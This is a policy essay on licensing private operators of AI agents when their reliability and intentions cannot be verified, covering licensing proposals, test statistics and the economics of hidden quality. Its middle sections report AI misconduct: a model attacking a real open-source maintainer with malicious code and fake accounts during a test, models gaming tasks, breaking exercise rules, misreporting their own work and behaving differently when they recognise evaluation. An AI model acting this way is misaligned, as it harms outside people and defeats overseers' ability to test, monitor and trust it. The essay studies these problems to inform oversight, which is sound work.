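# Licensing private operators of powerful AI agents when their reliability and intentions cannot be verified

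## What a licence is and why one was proposed for AI

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks all operate under licences. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and several AI companies have proposed requiring licences for the most powerful AI systems. However, nobody, including the regulator, can reliably check in advance how such a system will behave or what the people who build and run it intend. This problem is much less severe for aircraft and medicines.

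### Agents, developers and operators

An AI model is a very large neural network that gets its abilities from training on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines with little human direction. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) lists making contracts, sending emails and running code among the things an agent can do. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. An agent that succeeded would probably sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, and perhaps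 hire people.

Suppose a small kitchenware wholesaler uses an AI agent to compare suppliers, negotiate by email, place orders and pay from the firm's account. The wholesaler is the operator, the business that puts the agent to work. It pays a large AI company, the developer, for access to the underlying model. The developer decides how to train and test the model, while the operator decides what to tell the agent and which bank account it can use. If the agent buys stock the wholesaler can't sell, or lies to a supplier to get a discount, either company or both may have caused the problem.

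### The four parts of a licence

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief, define licensing as a duty to apply for and receive government approval before engaging in a specified activity, often after meeting set criteria or showing competence. A workable scheme has to settle four things:

- the activity that the law forbids without the licence
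- the test that an applicant must pass to get it
- the conditions that the holder must observe afterwards
- the grounds on which the authority may suspend or revoke it

A hypothetical licence for the wholesaler shows how the parts of a licence fit together. The law might forbid any business to let an agent spend more than $50,000 a month without a person approving each order. To get a licence to do this, the wholesaler would have to show that someone on its staff can supervise the agent and that the firm can pay for the agent's mistakes. It would then have to log every transaction and report serious errors, and it would lose the licence if it hid one.

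After an operator passes the test and starts the agent, the licence's conditions and the threat of losing it still apply, so a licence with a weak test can still have some effect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an early detailed case for licensing AI. It describes a similar arrangement in existing high-risk industries, where a company first obtains permission, then reports regularly to the government and follows rules that make the activity safer. In European banking, the supervisor can also withdraw the permission.

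### Rules that resemble licences

Registration requires giving the authorities identifying information, but they do not decide whether the activity may go ahead. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a registry of this kind for frontier models in July 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test.

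A registration scheme can amount to licensing, whatever the statute is called, if an official can refuse permission or take it back. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), the Stanford group's longer article, points out that many registration regimes require the government to approve the entry, which makes the registrar a licensor. Hadfield's registry comes close to licensing because commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration is valid, so suspending the registration would quickly stop its sale. She suggests the same power to suspend registration for individual agents.

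Certification is a finding that a product or company meets a stated standard. It can be voluntary, as in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under that proposal, developers could opt in to certification by private bodies, which a government commission would license. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer that lost its certificate would lose this protection but could stay in business.

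The European Union's AI Act comes closer to licensing. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* notes that the Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI, which means showing that the product meets the Act's requirements. Like a licence, the assessment must be obtained before the product goes into use. But it covers only the product. No authority decides whether the company should be in the business at all, and a company whose product conforms needs no further permission to sell it. This difference may seem small if the only aim is to keep bad products off the market, but it matters more if the concern is who sells or runs them.

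In an audit, an auditor checks whether a system complies with a rule or standard. New York City, for instance, places the duty on operators by making employers responsible for bias audits of the automated tools they use in hiring. A separate rule determines what happens after a bad audit, and a licence can supply that rule by making a clean audit a condition. Guha and colleagues doubt that audits achieve much alone, because auditors may approve systems without real scrutiny when standards are malleable and the audited company pays them.

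Disclosure duties oblige a company to publish information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly imposes duties of this kind. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, revise it every year, and issue a report on each new frontier model before release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

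These duties carry real penalties, but SB 53 does not require a licence. A developer that has published its documents can release the model the same day. No official has to approve the release, and there is no permission to revoke. The wholesaler has no duties under SB 53 either, because the law binds only developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

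Liability lets anyone act but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Under liability alone, the wholesaler could start its agent tomorrow, and a court would examine its precautions only after someone sued. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that a rule applied only afterwards would come too late.

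### What the licence attaches to

Legislators can attach a licence to a model, the company that developed it, an operator or a single agent. If the licence attaches to the model, the wholesaler needs no licence of its own but can build its agent only on models that officials have cleared. If it attaches to the developer, the wholesaler can use whatever a licensed company sells, including models that no official has examined, but loses its supplier if that company loses its licence. If it attaches to the operator, the wholesaler must apply, pass the test and keep to the conditions. If it attaches to the agent, the wholesaler needs another licence when it sets up a second agent to answer customers' complaints, and officials can stop one agent without stopping the other.

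A separate choice is which stages of work need a licence. Smith illustrated a chain of licences with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for licensing before release because thieves can steal a model that is still in the laboratory, and companies use models internally before any customer sees them.

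In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to using features of the model to decide who is regulated. Most proposals identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold in that year's main Californian bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers, identified for example by their research spending, and they leave open how strict the rules should be. Their objection to the threshold is convincing, but their proposal was not meant for firms like the wholesaler, whose conduct it would affect only through the terms of the developer's contract.

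### The calls of 2023 and what followed

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. One senator asked the witnesses what they would enact if the decision were theirs alone. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first asked for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

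When another senator asked how any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field, Altman replied that he wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long while, and not for what models could do at the time. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was less specific. In it, he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", which leaves open whether an official could ever refuse an applicant.

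Another witness, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus, wanted a review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration gives to medicines, in which the company must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. His example was Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. Christina Montgomery of IBM, also a witness, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. She also pointed out that existing agencies could already act within their own fields.

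Within days, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* complained that hardly anyone had worked out how Altman's scheme would operate. It also raised an objection that still holds. People who fear very capable AI expect it to be good at deceiving humans, so such a system could pass the regulator's tests by pretending to be weaker and more benign than it is.

*Frontier AI Regulation* gave a fuller argument for licensing in July. It argued that ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule, while a licensing requirement can stop the activity before it starts. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

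Two months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an outline for legislation. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The outline is fairly clear about which activities need a licence and on what conditions, but it sets no standard that the audits or testing must meet and names no grounds for losing the licence. The sentence that sets out the requirement uses the word "register", so it is a little unclear whether the companies would need a licence or only have to register.

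Congress did not enact this outline or a rival plan by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham for a commission with the power to license the largest technology platforms. Guha and colleagues had noted that some of the companies asking for licensing stood to gain from it, because licences also keep out competitors.

Over the next two years legislators turned to lighter rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, though even that bill did not require a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, left out the shutdown requirement and focused on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. CSIS found that across the American states the heaviest proposals failed, while those that copied existing industry practice became law.

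Altman also reversed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring the government's prior approval of models would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this with his earlier testimony.

Interest in licensing AI revived in 2026 because of what the models could do. In April Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The director of the White House's National Economic Council then spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June was voluntary and, as the Hoover Institution notes, expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet that summer export controls briefly forced Anthropic to disable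 two models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

Altman's position then shifted again. In September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

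## What cannot be verified about an AI agent or its operator

Before licensing the kitchenware wholesaler to run its purchasing agent, an official would want to know the agent's reliability (how often it makes mistakes), the agent's goals, the operator's competence (whether the wholesaler's staff can supervise the agent) and the operator's intentions (what the wholesaler means to do with it). It helps to keep these four unknowns separate, because the operator's intentions don't determine whether the agent is reliable or what goals it acts on. For example, a well-meaning firm can run an agent that lies to suppliers.

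### Who knows what

Reliability is how often the agent does what it should, across all the situations it will meet. The developer has seen the agent's test results, and the wholesaler has seen how the agent handled last month's orders. Neither knows what the agent will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through a delivery. Either company may also know of failures it hasn't disclosed.

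Nobody can look up an agent's goals, because developers don't write them into the model. They train it by rewarding some behaviour, and it may learn to pursue something else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Anyone watching could see that mistake, but it is much harder to tell an agent with the intended goal from one that has only learned to behave well under observation. Tests for this are also newer than tests of ability. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls them nascent, because they must establish what a model will do as well as what it can do.

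The wholesaler's managers know a fair amount about their own competence, such as who is on staff and how many hours those people can spare. But they don't know whether the staff would notice a serious error in time, and they may only find out when one happens.

Intentions are different because the operator does know them. But the wholesaler can't prove that it has no plan to deceive its suppliers, since a dishonest firm would say the same thing. Its intentions may also change. If it is in financial trouble next year, it might give its agent instructions that its managers would reject today.

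### Observable and verifiable facts

Contract economists distinguish facts that the parties can observe from facts that they can verify, meaning prove to a court or another outsider at a reasonable cost. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), describes a hypothetical power plant that builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. Coal can contain too many impurities for the contract to list. Ten years later the mine may supply coal with a high ash content, which costs the plant more to burn, and still be within its rights. Both companies can see the ash, but the contract gives a court no clear standard to enforce.

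Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward that a developer uses in training to an incomplete contract, because it covers only the situations the developer thought of. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding the vase. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each. A developer therefore can't certify that its model has exactly the right goals, because it has never fully specified them.

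A licensing authority's options depend on why a fact is missing. If a company keeps a record of its agent's failures but won't share it, the authority can demand the record and punish a refusal. If the company knows its intentions are good but can't prove it, a demand for proof mostly burdens honest applicants. If nobody has measured how often the agent fails in some situation, there is no record to demand, and someone has to measure it.

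Economists call the wholesaler's plans on the day it applies "hidden information" and the instructions it gives the agent six months later "hidden action." Even a perfect examination of the application would reveal nothing about those later instructions.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testing is the obvious way to measure reliability, and simple statistics show how much of it a regulator would need. Suppose the agent fails with the same probability *p* in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

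(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

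How low the bound should be depends on how much harm a wrong licensing decision could do. If the wholesaler's agent places 100 orders a day and fails once in a million orders, the firm can expect one failure every 27 years. If a million firms use the same model in the same way, they can expect about 100 failures a day between them.

Three million trials may be feasible for short tasks. If each takes an hour and the tester runs 1,000 copies of the agent at once, the trials take about four months, though someone also has to judge the results. Much smaller tests can reveal frequent failures. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models gamed their tasks, seeking a high score without doing the work, in 25 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that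 wide is useful to a buyer, but even a model with no failures in 25 independent trials could have a true failure rate above 10%.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes the trials resemble real use. Suppose the developer tested the purchasing agent with honest suppliers. In use, some suppliers will try to trick it with whatever wording works best, and the bound does not cover those attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that fixed tests cover known problems in selected settings, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина).

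The bound also stops applying when the model changes. If the developer retrains the model after three million clean trials, those trials tested only the old version. Even if the model stays the same, the bound stops applying when the wholesaler gives the agent new instructions or access to another account.

Making a licence depend on a test can also weaken the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from economics that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure. A developer that needs a certain score for its licence has a similar incentive. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model in the Astra line, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

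### Models that recognise tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it fails to recognise provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. An agent that recognises 96% of three million trials leaves 120,000 that provide such evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. If it recognises every trial, even a perfect record provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

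The calculation is a worst case, but its 96% figure comes from one of AISI's pre-release tests. In 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, or that considering the possibility made it behave better.

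Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all recent Anthropic models.

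The card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, those choices changed, which is cheema's main complaint. The complaint seems fair, because a regulator who reads the 43% figure knows to discount the audit but not by how much. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says the awareness makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

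OpenAI's models show a similar trend. The safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade news site. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. We can't use these percentages to rank one company's models against another's, because the tests and definitions differ.

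A model that knows when it is being tested may still behave as well or better outside tests. РБК-Украина also describes an OpenAI study in which the models that reasoned most about how they would be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but OpenAI needed data from real use to discover it, which a regulator deciding before release would not have.

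### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

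*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to the older Opus 4.8's. AISI warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and the public cannot use Mythos 5 in the configuration used for those runs. Still, Anthropic's launch assessment had given little warning of these events.

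AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and it had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. Since specialists in testing dangerous models made these mistakes, an official can hardly assume that a kitchenware wholesaler would set up its agent correctly.

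In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in simulation for AISI. They started with the summary of its earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from there, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

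After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it continued attacking in all 25 runs. With an explicit instruction not to attack as well, it continued attacking in three of 25 runs.

The team also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

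| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 about equal, but their rates here were far apart. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most of its runs, so its true rate may be higher than 8%.

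OpenAI built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The order was reversed in AISI's test, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests measured somewhat different things, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. But an official who relied on only one test would have preferred a different model depending on which test it was.

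The results with zero failures are also uncertain. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, and if those runs were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 1%. But the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times, and if the repeats tended to turn out alike, the bound would be closer to 3%. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

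### Statements, internal readings and company records

An official who asked the agent directly couldn't rely much on its answer. In the replays, six of the seven models compared frequently went on attacking in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. In an earlier AISI study, five models broke the rules of hacking exercises in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When questioned afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

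The reasoning a model writes while it works is more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not have analysed the incident without it. But Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted those reasons might have let the attack through. This kind of evidence may also be getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

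The applicant's assurances have a different weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain with a classic model of hiring. A degree can help an employer identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided that less able people find it much harder to get one. But a careless firm can promise to supervise an agent as easily as a careful one, so the promise doesn't help a regulator tell them apart. Penalties for false statements help when someone can later prove the statements false. They would discourage the wholesaler from inventing two supervisors, but would do little to stop it from lying about its intentions.

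Interpretability tools can reveal things that don't appear in a model's output or its developer's statements. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported internal signs that the model was aware of breaking the rules while it took reckless actions for a user. It also found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without its output mentioning it. But investigators may miss a goal that they don't know how to look for. Developers also control access to the model's internals, so a regulator would need its own access, or an independent laboratory, to check their findings.

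Company records are good evidence of what has already happened. After four other incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its past transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Records of use can also reveal what testing missed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, but the model's most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

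Verification is difficult because the company owns the records and decides what to share. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the Prime Minister on 30 November 2026 that developers set their own limits on acceptable danger and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them. A legal power to inspect and copy the records would make some of what the company knows verifiable.

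### What officials can still check

Officials can verify many facts about an applicant, such as a wholesaler that uses an agent to order stock. They can establish who owns and runs the firm, and which version of which model it uses. Its accounts and insurance policy show whether it could pay for the damage if the agent ordered a large quantity of the wrong goods. Security specialists can try to break into its systems. Court judgments and old incident reports show how the firm behaved when something went wrong before, which is one reason regulators in other industries use fitness tests.

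Logs can show which orders the agent placed, what it paid and what it told suppliers, as long as neither the agent nor the wholesaler can alter them and someone reads them. They don't show why the agent did these things.

The limits around an agent may be the most useful thing to check, because they can work whatever its goals are. If the wholesaler's bank refuses any payment above a set amount, an official can test this by attempting a larger one. AISI similarly concluded after its incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. But a limit restricts only what it covers, so a payment cap won't stop the agent from lying in an email.

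Venture capitalists have a related problem because they can't fully specify a start-up founder's decisions in a contract. According to research Hart describes, their contracts often give the investor more control when a measurable result, such as earnings, falls below an agreed level, and nobody has to prove that the founder acted badly. A licence could similarly lower the wholesaler's spending limit after a set number of logged errors, whether the cause was a flaw in the model, a careless supervisor or a dishonest instruction.

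## The argument for licensing when little can be verified

A licensing authority can lower the wholesaler's spending limit without knowing whether its agent, its staff or its intentions are at fault. The argument for licensing under ignorance depends on powers like this as much as on tests. It has four premises:

- Some agents could cause harm too large or too permanent to repair.
- The prospect of paying damages deters too little, because the firms responsible could not pay for such harm.
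- A regulator can either pick out dangerous applicants better than chance or limit what every licence holder can do.
- The harm that licensing prevents exceeds the benefit that it costs.

The argument needs all four, and they have to hold for the particular agents that the law would cover.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The wholesaler's agent might waste the firm's money and cheat a few suppliers, and a court could order the firm to repay them. An agent that can break into computer networks could do much worse. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, dealt with "critical harms", which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They think frontier systems may soon make it possible to carry out large cyber attacks and develop biological weapons.

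The obvious objection is that nobody has shown how likely these risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that experts disagree about how to measure them and when they will arise. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission calls the AI apocalypse hypothetical and would first address fraud and discrimination, which are already illegal.

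That objection was stronger in 2024. Since then Anthropic has held back a model because of its hacking ability, and Mythos 5 has tried to plant malicious code in a real project during AISI's exercise. Neither event was a catastrophe, so the premise is still a judgement about risk. The premise seems reasonable for agents with strong hacking or biological skills, but weak for most agents that do office work. One flaw could make thousands of purchasing agents fail together, but that would be a reason to license the developer of their shared model, not each wholesaler.

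### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a firm with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. It would refuse to spend $100,000 on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

The largest developers, by contrast, are worth many billions and can pay for $500 million of damage, and victims can sue them instead of a small operator. This is a problem for the argument, because most licensing proposals cover the large developers and leave out the small operators, whom the threat of damages deters least.

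Even a rich developer can't pay for every harm, though, and no payment makes up for mass casualties. Victims may also struggle to prove whether the developer or the operator caused the harm. The threat of damages won't deter an operator who intends harm and expects to escape detection. Liability therefore works only partly for developers and poorly for operators who have few assets or intend harm.

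### How well a test has to sort

The third premise requires only a test that dangerous applicants fail more often than safe ones, even if the test is inaccurate. This makes the premise less doubtful than it looks after what testers have found about hidden goals and evaluation awareness.

Suppose 10,000 firms apply to run a certain kind of agent, and 500 of them (5%) are dangerous, meaning they would cause serious harm if licensed. The test passes 95% of the 9,500 safe applicants, which is 9,025 firms. If it also passes 90% of the dangerous ones, 450 of them get a licence and make up 4.7% of licence holders. If it passes only 10%, 50 get a licence and make up about 0.55%.

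Let *B* be the benefit from one safe holder and *H* the harm from one dangerous holder. Licensing everyone who passes the weaker test produces a net benefit of

9,025 × *B* − 450 × *H*

which is positive as long as *H* is less than about 20 times *B*. With the better test, the limit is about 180 times *B*. Above these limits the regulator would do better to refuse everyone.

There is also a lower limit, because the test excludes safe firms too. The weaker test excludes 50 dangerous firms and 475 safe ones, so it is better than admitting everyone only if *H* is more than 9.5 times *B*. The table shows the range in which each test is worth having, ignoring the cost of running the scheme.

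| Dangerous applicants who pass | Dangerous share of holders | Better than open entry if *H*/*B* is above | Better than a ban if *H*/*B* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 19 | 19 |
| 90% | 4.7% | 9.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.55% | 1.1 | 180 |

In the top row, dangerous and safe firms pass equally often, so there is no range in which the regulator should license only the firms that pass. It should admit every firm if *H* is less than 19 times *B*, which makes the licence a formality, and refuse every firm if *H* is more than that, which amounts to a ban.

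The weaker test is useful only in a narrow range, and nobody knows *H* well enough to say whether a real agent falls within that range. The share of dangerous applicants is just as uncertain. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the range's upper limit would rise from 20 to about 105.

A test can also be worse than chance, because an agent that sets out to deceive may pass more easily than an honest but clumsy one. If 5% of applicants were dangerous, and 99% of those passed compared with 95% of safe applicants, dangerous firms would make up 5.2% of licence holders, slightly more than with no test.

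### Limits that replace a better test

The formula multiplies the number of dangerous holders by the harm each one does, so cutting that harm to a ninth helps as much as cutting the number of dangerous holders from 450 to 50. A regulator who can't improve the test can try to limit the harm instead, for example by capping what an agent may spend or restricting which systems it may enter.

Suppose *H* is 100 times *B*, and count everything in units of *B*. Open entry produces a net loss of 40,500, and the weaker test reduces the loss only to 35,975. The better test turns it into a gain of 4,025. If licence conditions limit the harm from each dangerous firm to 10, the weaker test produces a gain of 4,525, slightly more than the better test does without conditions.

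This assumes that the conditions always work and don't reduce each safe firm's benefit. If they reduce that benefit by a fifth, the gain falls to 2,720. If they don't reduce it but one dangerous firm in ten evades them and does the full harm, the gain falls to 475. A regulator who relies on conditions therefore needs ones that a determined firm, or its agent, can't easily evade.

### The economics of hidden quality

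*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) set out economists' standard model of a market in which sellers know more than buyers. Its example is second-hand cars, whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality of *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer, who cannot tell the cars apart, then values a car at only three-quarters of *p*, so nobody buys at any price.

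A minimum standard can revive this market. If the law bars every car with a quality below *L*, the average quality on offer at price *p* rises to (*L* + *p*)/2. A buyer will then pay any price up to 3*L*. When *L* is two-thirds, all the remaining cars can sell at a price of 2. The standard removes a third of the cars but recovers eight-ninths of the gains from trade possible if buyers could see quality.

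Akerlof listed licensing among several institutions that reduce this kind of uncertainty, along with guarantees, brand names, and hotel and restaurant chains. In 1979 Hayne Leland analyzed minimum standards formally and found that they raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible remedy. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that standards can help or harm, and concluded that hidden quality alone doesn't justify them.

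These models support licensing AI agents less than they might seem to, because they depend on someone recognising substandard cars, and a regulator often can't recognise substandard agents. The models also deal with harm to buyers, whereas a dangerous agent may mainly harm strangers. Buyers might still choose an agent they knew was cheap and reckless towards other people, so there is a reason to regulate even when buyers are perfectly informed.

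*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) is more useful here because it models a licence that can work without anyone measuring quality. The licence requires professionals to invest in training, which makes good work more likely. This may raise the total benefit if customers can't observe the training, but if they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, since customers could have chosen for themselves. Even when licensing helps overall, it tends to favour customers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who would accept less.

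The wholesaler's equivalent of medical training might be two qualified supervisors and a system for stopping the agent. An official can check both, but a supplier who deals with the agent by email can't. The argument's weak point is that these precautions may not make agents safer. Nobody has much experience of supervising powerful agents, whereas medical schools have long experience of what doctors need to know.

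### Prices and quality in licensed occupations

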